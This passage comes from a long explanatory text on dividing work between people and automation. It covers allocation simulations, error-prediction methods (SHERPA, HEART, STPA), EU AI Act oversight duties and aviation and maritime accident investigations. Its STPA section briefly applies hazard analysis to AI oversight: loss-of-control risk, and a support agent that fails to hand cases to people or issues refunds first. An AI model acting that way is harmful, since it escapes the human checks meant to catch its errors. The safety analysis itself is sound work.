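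4. The allocation suits the pace and timing of the work.
5. The allocation results from deliberate design decisions.

The Fitts list covers only the first of the five. The fifth rules out leaving people with whatever tasks the engineers could not automate. The second, third and fourth are hard to judge on paper because they depend on what else is happening at the same time.

Pritchett, Feigh, So-Young Kim and others at Georgia Tech therefore built a simulation to compare allocations. It modelled a pilot and an airliner's automation during a descent into Los Angeles, under four allocations:

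- **Highly automated:** air traffic controllers send instructions straight to the flight computer, which plans and flies the descent. Airlines did not yet use this arrangement.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer.
- **Mixed:** the computer follows the route, while the pilot manages the descent.
- **Mostly manual:** the pilot chooses each heading, speed and altitude, and the autopilot holds it.

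The researchers ran 90 simulated flights with each allocation. They varied how closely the pilot monitored the aircraft and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once. Some flights included a late descent, a change of route or an unexpected tailwind. The table gives four of the measures Johnson reports. A mismatch is a function the automation performs but the pilot is responsible for. The next column gives the share of functions, from broad goals to detailed control, that belong entirely to the pilot or entirely to the automation. The number of actions comes from the flights with no practical limit on how many tasks the pilot could handle at once. The interruptions are those the automation caused while the pilot was working through a checklist or briefing.

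| Allocation | Mismatches | Functions with a single owner | Pilot's actions per flight | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 67% | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 71% | 544 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 1 | 67% | 902 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 76% | 773 | 1.03 |

No allocation was best on every measure. The mostly manual one had the clearest division of work and no mismatches, but the pilot had more to do and the automation interrupted more often. The extra interruptions seem to have come mainly from a warning about excess speed.

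The mixed allocation required the most actions, because the pilot had to operate the controls for the descent and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. It required significantly more actions, in the statistical sense, than the two more automated allocations. The difference between those two and the mostly manual allocation was not statistically significant, so the simulation doesn't establish that heavy automation saved the pilot work compared with flying mostly by hand.

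The mismatch column contains a zero only because the researchers treated the autopilot as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, since regulators would have certified it for those tasks. If only people can be responsible, every allocation gains three mismatches, and the column becomes 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but even in the mostly manual allocation, the pilot is responsible for three tasks that the autopilot performs.

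A pilot who can see the heading and disconnect the autopilot has the information and authority to correct the heading, so a mismatch of this sort is not always a fault. It does mean that the pilot must monitor the autopilot, and it becomes a fault if the pilot cannot monitor or intervene.

When the simulated pilot reached the limit on simultaneous tasks, the model delayed or dropped lower-priority actions, often beginning with monitoring. These actions included checks on the functions with mismatches. This result follows from the researchers' decision to give most monitoring a low priority, so it is not a finding about real pilots. The assumption is plausible, though, and it means that under the highly automated allocation, a busy pilot remains responsible for three functions that nobody is watching.

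### Planning how people and machines will support each other

Counting mismatches shows where somebody has to monitor, but not what that person needs in order to do it. *Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) addresses this with a method developed for robots that work with people. Its main tool is an interdependence table. The analyst lists each task and the abilities it requires, then judges whether each person or machine could do the task reliably alone, do it with some risk of failure, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The analyst also considers whether the others can help, and whether their help is essential or would just make the work faster or more reliable.

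The analyst uses these answers to work out what the performer and the supporter must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must be able to direct. The original method shows the ratings as colours, but the table below uses words. It covers two parts of the tube rupture analysis, and its ratings are illustrative.

| Task and ability needed | If the computer performs it | If the crew performs it | What the design must provide |
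|---|---|---|---|
| Check that samples reach the radiation monitors (3.1.2): detect flow in the lines | The computer can do it, but a sensor may fail. The crew can make it more reliable by checking the valves. | The crew can do it, but may forget when busy. The computer can make it more reliable with a reminder. | **Observe:** which lines are shut, and what shut them. **Predict:** when the safety systems will shut them. **Direct:** a way to reopen them. |
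| Isolate the leaking generator (4): know which one it is and close its valves | The computer needs help. The crew must confirm the generator. | The crew can do it alone. The computer can speed it up by displaying the right valves. | **Observe:** the evidence, and the position of each valve. **Predict:** which valves will close, and in what order. **Direct:** a way to stop the sequence or reopen a valve. |

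The last column is the most useful because an engineer can use it to design displays and controls. The first row, for instance, calls for a message that the safety systems have shut the sampling lines, which would have helped the crew at Palo Verde. The computer also has to detect what the operator does. If it doesn't detect that an operator has closed a valve by hand, it may continue with a sequence that no longer fits the state of the plant.

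A full table for a power station would be very long, and its ratings are judgements that another analyst might make differently. It also leaves out time, which designers still have to test in a simulator. The method is probably most worth the effort for functions where mismatches occur.

A finished design should say who in the crew is responsible for each task, because "the crew" is too vague. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, criticised allocation methods for assuming that groups of people will automatically work well as teams. One of their counterexamples is social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than when they work alone or when others can measure their contribution. If two operators share the job of checking the computer's diagnosis, each may leave it to the other. The design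 should therefore specify which operator checks the diagnosis and whom that operator tells.

### Who takes the blame

Naming a person to do a check makes it more likely that somebody does it, but it also makes that person easier to blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that responsibility for a failure often falls on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. Elish drew on a small number of prominent accidents, so the paper shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

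If individuals were no longer held answerable for what automated systems do, an injured person might find that nobody has to explain what happened or put it right. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes this danger. Many people contribute to a computer system, and when it causes harm, each can point to somebody else. Being answerable also gives a person a reason to act before an accident. A supervisor who will have to answer for an isolation decision is more likely to complain about a broken radiation monitor than one who will not.

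Both arguments can be right, because Elish objects to blaming people for things they could not control, and a plant can still name people as responsible for what they do control. For the tube rupture, the supervisor could be responsible for weighing the evidence on the display and confirming a generator. An engineering manager could be responsible for testing the diagnostic computer and maintaining the monitors, and the plant's management for providing enough trained staff. If operators cannot fully control a safety system, the plant could name the system's designers, or whoever set the policy behind it, as responsible.

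The division works only if the supervisor can refuse approval. If managers treat every refusal as a delay, the supervisor has responsibility for the decision without authority over it. The plant should then either give the supervisor that authority or record that somebody else made the decision.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these conditions legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers, who develop the systems or have them developed, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

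- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 mostly concerns information and the technical means to intervene. Article 26 adds authority, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that appoints an overseer without the necessary authority has not complied with Article 26. Both articles place duties on organisations, and neither makes the overseer answerable for every error the system makes.

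Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply. A diagnostic computer that uses machine learning in a European nuclear plant might therefore qualify. Software that ranks job applicants generally would, but software that drafts summary reports about a workforce, as in the British example, probably would not.

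Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no test of whether overseers catch errors. Oversight would probably not count as effective if nobody had time to press the stop button, but providers, standards bodies and regulators still have to work out how to show that oversight is effective. Simulator trials with trained people and automation that is sometimes wrong would be good evidence, and designers need to run them anyway.

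As adopted, the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Organisations should check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

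## Predicting the errors a proposed allocation will cause

Suppose the plant provisionally adopts the arrangement in which a computer ranks the possible diagnoses, an operator confirms which generator is leaking, and the computer then closes that generator's valves. Before anyone builds it, an analyst can try to predict where the operators will make errors. An analyst using David Embrey's 1986 Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) does this by examining the lowest-level steps of a task table one at a time.

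### From a task table to an error table

As Stanton and Baber explain in *Error by design*, the analyst first classifies each step as acting (such as pressing a button), retrieving information, checking, selecting between alternatives, or communicating. Each type has its own list of possible errors. For example, an operator may omit a check, do only part of it, or check the wrong thing. With help from someone who knows the work, the analyst keeps the credible errors, describes the consequences of each, and looks for a later step at which the operators could notice and correct it. The analyst then rates each error's probability and severity as low, medium or high, and suggests a remedy.

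The table below applies this procedure to three of the operators' steps. The entries are illustrative.

| Step and type | Credible error | Consequence | Chance of recovery | Probability; severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ranked diagnoses and the evidence for them (3.1.3): retrieval | Reads the top diagnosis but not the evidence | Misses a dead monitor or a closed sampling line | Fair: comparing the generators' water levels (3.2) may reveal the problem | Medium; medium | Show dead monitors and closed lines next to the diagnosis |
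| Confirm the leaking generator (3.2): selection | Selects generator 3 instead of generator 2 | The computer isolates an intact generator while the broken one keeps leaking | Good: the water level in generator 2 keeps rising | Low; high | Have the operator select the generator on a diagram that shows its level and radiation |
| Check that the valves have closed (4.1 and 4.2): checking | Omits the check because the computer reports that it has finished | Radioactive steam escapes through a stuck valve | Poor: the leak may not be obvious until much later | Medium; high | Show the measured position of each valve, not the command the computer sent |

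The third step takes this form only because the computer closes the valves. If the operators closed them by hand, the row would instead list errors such as closing the wrong valve. An analyst comparing two allocations therefore has to fill in a table for each. All three remedies change the display, and such changes cost much less before the plant has bought it.

### How many of the predicted errors happen

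Stanton and Baber tested SHERPA on a vending machine. Observers watched 75 purchases and saw nine types of error. Three groups of 36 students tried to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar with a 50p coin. All received general training on human error. One group had only that training, another also learned SHERPA, and the third also learned Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), a method of mapping the states a machine can be in and looking for moves between them that a user could make but should not.

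Both structured methods led to better error predictions than general training did. The SHERPA group predicted more of the errors that occurred than the TAFEI group did, but also raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, students repeated their analyses on three occasions, and their results correlated only moderately from one occasion to the next (about 0.4 to 0.6).

Experts did better in an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground, which Stanton and Baber summarise. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 of 15 types of error, and observers of more than 300 purchases saw nine of the 12, so a quarter of the predictions were false alarms. TAFEI predicted 10 types, and observers saw them all, so the expert using SHERPA must have missed at least one. If the 15 types include everything the observers saw, SHERPA's hit rate was between 75 and 90 percent. A false alarm rate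 in the strict sense is harder to calculate, because it depends on how many errors that never happened the researchers count as possible.

These results are encouraging, although the Underground study had only two analysts. SHERPA's tendency to predict too many errors is tolerable for a nuclear plant, where a false alarm may take a few minutes to discuss but a missed error could be serious. Stanton and Baber warn, however, that too many false alarms could ruin the method's credibility. A larger problem is that buying a ticket is a simple, frequent task. Observers can watch hundreds of purchases, but the 1996 review of tube ruptures covered only ten cases, and the hardest part of those was a diagnosis.

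### Putting a number on an error

The ratings in a SHERPA table do not show whether an error is likely enough to justify a different allocation. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, gives a numerical estimate. The analyst chooses the closest of nine general types of task, each with a base rate of error under good conditions. The analyst then identifies the adverse conditions that apply, from a list of 38. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the error rate, and the analyst judges what share of that effect is present. The formula, which *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* applies to electrical work, multiplies the base rate by the following factor for each condition:

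(multiplier − 1) × share of effect + 1

A share of 0 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and a share of 1 gives the full multiplier.

Suppose the operators have to isolate the leaking generator themselves, following a written procedure. The closest task type is shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, which has a base error rate of 0.003. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives multipliers of about 11 for time pressure and 17 for unfamiliarity with the task. The shares in the table are invented. In the first case the operators regularly practise the step, and in the second they rarely do it because the computer normally does.

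| | Multiplier | Practised step: share | Practised step: factor | Rare step: share | Rare step: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| **Error probability** | | | **0.003 × 3.0 × 2.6 = 0.023** | | **0.003 × 3.0 × 9.0 = 0.081** |

Automation has made the step rare, which more than triples the chance that the operators will get it wrong each time they do it. Automation can still be the better choice because they do it less often. If the computer isolates the right generator in 99 percent of ruptures and the crew takes over in the rest, the overall probability of failure is 0.01 × 0.081, or about 0.0008. On these figures, automation would be worse than manual isolation only if the computer failed in more than 29 percent of ruptures.

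This calculation favors the computer because it assumes the crew always notices when the computer has failed. The computer may also fail in the same confusing cases that crews find hardest, in which case the probability of 0.081 would be too low.

The multipliers are uncertain too. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers met their criteria for evidence on error rates. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the two in the example, sometimes because they had found no new evidence. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3 based on a few studies. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4; people are least reliable at about three in the morning.

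HEART treats the conditions as independent, so its estimates can exceed 1, the highest possible probability. With time pressure, unfamiliarity and inconsistent displays all at their full effect, the estimate for this task would be 0.003 × 11 × 17 × 3, or about 1.7.

Even so, HEART's estimates bear some relation to real error rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, reports that Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two similar methods against known values. They found a significant overall correlation and an average precision of 72 percent. Such tests commonly count an estimate as precise if it is within a factor of ten of the real rate. By that standard, an estimate of 0.023 would be precise if the real rate were anywhere from 0.0023 to 0.23.

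### Predictions compared with real crews

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, is the most relevant test for the tube rupture. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, the field that estimates error probabilities. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant worked in a full-scope simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts made 14 sets of predictions, one of them with HEART. The assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw the crews' results.

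Each crew handled an ordinary tube rupture and a harder one, in which a steam line also broke and the radiation readings did not reveal the leak. At the end of the harder scenario, a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had used it to lower the pressure. The display correctly showed the valve as open to half the crews and wrongly showed it as closed to the other half. The table lists the tasks from hardest to easiest according to the researchers, who considered the tasks in rows five to seven equally difficult.

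| Task | Scenario | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Harder; display shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | Harder | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the coolant pressure | Harder | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the coolant pressure | Ordinary | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | Ordinary | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the coolant | Ordinary | 1 of 14 |
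| Cool the coolant | Harder | 0 of 14 |
| Respond to the leaking relief valve within 5 minutes | Harder; display shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | Ordinary | 0 of 14 |

Failure often meant missing a strict time limit. Every crew eventually isolated the right generator in both scenarios, and none lost control of the reactor. The crews were also smaller than usual and worked in an unfamiliar screen-based control room, so these results don't give failure rates for a real plant. But all seven crews whose display showed the wrong valve position failed, and all seven whose display showed the right one succeeded. This is good evidence for remedies that show operators the actual state of the equipment.

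The predictions were much less consistent. Even excluding the highest and lowest for each task, the estimates differed by a factor of up to 100. Many were too low for the two hardest tasks. The crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while they followed the emergency procedures, but some analysts assumed that diagnosis would give them no further trouble by that stage. Others described the difficulties correctly but did not raise their error probabilities to match.

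Taken together, the predictions put the four hardest tasks in the right order, but they did not clearly separate the easier ones. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so plant staff can't treat any one method's estimates as an upper limit. Methods that described in detail how a crew might fail gave better explanations, but their estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

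HEART was among the best methods at ranking the tube rupture tasks, but not at ranking the tasks in a second pair of scenarios, in which the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The assessors criticised HEART's lack of a scale for judging the share of each condition's effect. They also noted that the HEART team repeatedly used the task type with the 0.003 base rate from the example above, although it was not a clear match. Only one team used HEART, so the study cannot separate the quality of the method from the skill of the analysts.

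The loss-of-water scenarios also tested predictions about recovery. In the harder version, seven of ten crews started an emergency method of cooling only after the steam generators ran dry, but all seven did so in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts had assumed that crews who failed the first time would be more likely to fail again, and they overestimated the chance of failure on the second attempt. The crews had been relying on false water-level readings, which became easier to recognise as the accident went on. Analysts filling in the recovery column of a SHERPA table should therefore consider what new information the operators will receive after the error.

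### How to use the estimates

Even a study of this size cannot check small probabilities. When no crew fails in 14 attempts, the NRC study puts the probability of failure between about 0.0001 and 0.13. Both results of the HEART example, 0.023 and 0.081, are inside that range. Fourteen crews would average 0.3 failures at the lower rate and 1.1 at the higher, so an experiment like this could easily fail to distinguish the two rates.

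A threefold difference between two teams' estimates is not a good enough reason to prefer one allocation to another. Comparing two estimates by the same analyst is somewhat safer. In the HEART example, the base rate and the time pressure are the same in both cases and cancel out, so the ratio between the results depends only on how unfamiliar the step becomes. The analyst could be badly wrong about the base rate and still be right that automation makes the operators less reliable at this step.

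Designers can also check whether a decision would still hold if the estimates were badly wrong. If the operators' error rate on the rare step were ten times higher than estimated, at 0.81, the overall probability of failure with the computer would be 0.0081, still below the 0.023 for manual isolation. But if the true manual figure were also ten times lower than estimated, at 0.0023, manual isolation would be safer. The choice then depends on numbers that HEART cannot estimate precisely enough, and the designers need simulator trials or a design that works well either way.

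The NRC has since developed another method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, partly to make estimates more consistent between analysts. Its staff have also collected data on recovery from errors and on the combined effects of several adverse conditions, which HEART simply multiplies.

### Errors when every part works as designed

The simulator study also recorded a kind of failure that is easy to miss when analysing steps one at a time. In the ordinary scenario, the procedure told crews to cool the plant by releasing steam at the maximum rate. Four of the 14 crews did so when the pressure difference was large, which triggered an automatic protection system that shut the steam lines. Three of these crews did not immediately recognise what had happened. The problem arose from the interaction between the operators, who followed the written instruction, though with too little care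 in the researchers' view, and the protection system, which worked properly.

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, to look for such combinations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an unsafe action can occur even when every component in a control loop is working properly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages.

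1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be unsafe if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for the wrong length of time.
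4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The table applies the third stage to three commands in a tube rupture.

| Command | Unsafe if withheld | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if mistimed | Unsafe if wrongly prolonged or cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system shuts the blowdown lines | Contaminated water keeps leaving the generator | The radiation monitors on the lines lose their samples | The lines shut just before the crew needs a reading | The lines stay shut while the crew is still looking for the leak |
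| Safety system or operators inject water | The core loses coolant | Pressure forces more coolant through the break, when the core already has enough | Water arrives after the core has become too hot | Injection continues after the core is safe, or stops before it is |
| Computer isolates a generator | The leak continues | The computer isolates a generator that the plant needs for cooling | The valves close before the crew has weighed the evidence | The valves stay closed after the crew has found a mistake |

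The first row contains the problem at Palo Verde. In the fourth stage, the analyst would ask why the lines might stay shut too long. One reason is that the safety system gets no feedback about whether the crew has found the leak. Another is that the crew may not realise the lines are shut.

The analyst can also turn a hazard into a requirement by reversing it. If the hazard is that a generator leaks before anybody can identify it, the design must let the crew identify the leaking generator at all times until they have isolated it. For example, engineers could add another sampling route or a prompt to reopen the lines.

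Kovesdi includes STPA among the newer methods for allocating functions in nuclear plants because its control structure contains operators and organisations as well as equipment, and because designers can start while the plant is still a concept. The analysis can take little staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers found defects after working part-time for five months. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

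STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. Even this small table contains 12 ways for a command to be unsafe, and a plant that has to decide which matter most may still need rough estimates from a method like HEART. STPA also misses any interaction that the analyst leaves out of the control structure. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, argues that the field must move beyond individual errors to the failure of whole systems. For Palo Verde, that is a fair criticism of step-by-step methods. But SHERPA can find a confusing selection screen with much less work, so it makes sense to use SHERPA for the operators' individual steps and STPA for the connections between them.

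### STPA and AI systems

Recent research applies STPA to AI. Mylius found that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. He suggests using STPA to check for hazards those processes have missed. The method transfers easily because a controller can be a person, a team, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Mylius also expects language models to be able to do part of the analysis.

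In a customer support system where an AI passes difficult cases to a person, for example, the command to examine is "pass this case to a person". If the AI fails to give it when needed, a confident but wrong reply reaches the customer. If the AI gives it too readily, the staff have too many cases to check properly. The AI may also give it too late, after issuing a refund, or the case may stay in the queue so long that the customer gives up. All of these can happen without a software fault, and only the excess cases and the long waits would be obvious to the staff.

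*E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA for ethical requirements, since the method can count anything the people involved find unacceptable as a loss, including a loss of fairness. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk of people losing control of an AI system. One of its requirements is that safeguards and oversight always match the system's actual abilities and autonomy. If the abilities outgrow the safeguards, the system must detect this, and either the safeguards must improve or the AI must do less.

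That requirement covers a problem that an error table from the original design would not show. If a supplier updates the plant's diagnostic computer to handle more kinds of fault, the operators may have to confirm diagnoses they have no training to judge, even though their screen and procedure have not changed. The analyst would need to repeat the analysis after each update of this kind.

There is still less evidence for STPA in AI than for SHERPA or HEART in their own fields. Mylius demonstrates the method on one scenario and finds causes that a less structured analysis might miss. In a stronger test, analysts would use STPA before an AI system goes into service and then compare their predictions with the incidents that follow.

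## Accidents in which automation caused human error

An update that leaves operators confirming diagnoses they cannot judge creates a version of the problem that Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* for process plants and aircraft, long before either used machine learning. Her argument implies that automation will lead to particular kinds of human error, and official accident investigators have since found several of them.

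### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge saw two ironies in designers' attempts to remove the operator from a system because they consider the operator unreliable and inefficient. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Such figures are also hard to interpret, since people report some types of error more readily than others and disagree about where an error began. The second irony is that the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, perhaps with little support.

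Once a process is automated, the operator's job is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot and make the process swing around its target. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's corrections.

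Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from a computer within seconds doesn't have time to do this. Something is probably also wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

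Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. The operator must also judge the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The designers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of the results.

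That claim is too strong for many systems, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A pilot who could not calculate the most efficient descent can still see that the aircraft is descending four times too fast. Bainbridge's five-page paper is useful for identifying potential problems, but it does not estimate how often any of them leads to an error.

### Strasbourg, 1992: the wrong mode

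On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots had meant to descend at about 800 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) could not establish why, but considered the cause quite probably either a wrongly set number or mode confusion, in which the pilots mistook one autopilot mode for another. It considered an equipment failure very improbable.

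The autopilot could hold either a vertical speed or an angle of descent. One button switched between the two, and both used the same knob and display window. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "−3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "−33". The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach.

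The window also indicated the active mode, and the main instruments showed the speed of descent and the lowered nose. The commission thought these displays suited pilots who already knew what the aircraft was doing, but were unlikely to alert pilots who were mistaken about it. The crew were also busy. They had planned a different approach, and the controller's radar guidance left them to one side of the correct track. They had to line up with the runway, prepare the aircraft for landing and begin the descent at about the same time. Both pilots concentrated on the horizontal path and left the vertical one to the autopilot. They omitted many of the required call-outs and height checks, and the aircraft hit the ground about 45 seconds after it began to descend.

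The commission also examined the autopilot's certification. The certifiers had considered a fault that would send the autopilot a different descent value from the one the pilot had set. Flight tests suggested that crews would easily detect and correct it, so the certifiers assumed they would, and classed its consequences as minor above 400 feet. The commission objected that detection, like the fault itself, is a matter of probability.

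In the certification figures, the estimated rate of such faults was one in 100,000 flight hours, and the limit for catastrophic failures was one in a billion. If every undetected fault destroyed the aircraft, crews could miss no more than one fault in 10,000 without exceeding that limit. Nobody had shown that pilots were that reliable, and they had to use the same displays to notice their own mistakes. After the accident, the window showed two extra zeros in vertical speed mode, so the same setting read "−3300".

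### Royal Majesty, 1995: a silent change

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a satellite navigation antenna cable that came loose about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains how the fault went unnoticed for more than 34 hours.

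Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate left out the wind and sea that were pushing the ship west. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot was not programmed to read that mark. The manufacturer's engineers had expected a receiver with no signal to send blank or unchanging positions. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates.

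The ship had an alarm for bad position data. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared it with the receiver's position, and the alarm would sound if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed while the ship drifted.

The officers could have noticed a one-second series of chirps, or the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver, which was in the chart room behind the main console. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but with figures from the same receiver. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the true position when the ship ran aground. The depth alarm would probably have warned them, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it set to zero, the setting used in harbour.

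As the ship neared the coast, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected one and did not confirm which buoy it was. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the satellite receiver showed the ship on track. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

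The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that the board concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". That is unfair, because the finding names the second officer's inaction and the board criticised the watchkeeping at length. But the magazine is right that comparing two independent sources, an old rule of navigation, would have revealed the error whatever the receiver did.

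The officers' behaviour looks like automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. This is hard to establish because the system had worked well for more than three years, so frequent checks may have seemed pointless. But checking the Loran-C took little time, and an undetected error could wreck the ship.

### Air France 447, 2009: a sudden return of control

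Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain had already left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to take over, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

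The crew of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, whereas the failure on the Royal Majesty was silent. However, the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes a stall warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it.

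The stall warning then became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data it depended on, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning could start again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The accident closely resembles the takeover Bainbridge described, because the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude and no time to work out what was happening. The sudden handover made a serious error more likely but not inevitable. The BEA compared the flight with more than a dozen earlier cases in which crews lost their airspeed readings but kept control.

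### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: untested assumptions about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS soon after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*.

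The pilots had to keep the nose from dropping while the same false readings set off a stall warning and caused the instruments to disagree. Boeing expected pilots to treat the tail's movement as a known type of fault and switch off the motor that drove it. The Lion Air crew, whom nobody had told about MCAS, countered it many times but left the motor on. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off but could not move the tail by hand at high speed, and later turned the motor back on.

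The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares these responses with the ones Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading and the other alerts that came with it. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that the regulator's guidance allowed such assumptions and gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), also recommended a similar reassessment of most other passenger aircraft.

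The NTSB said it was not analysing the pilots' actions, so its findings do not establish how much the pilots contributed to the crashes. The designers' error is easier to identify. Their wrong assumption was a latent error because it did no harm until a sensor failed.

### Manawanui, 2024: an autopilot left on

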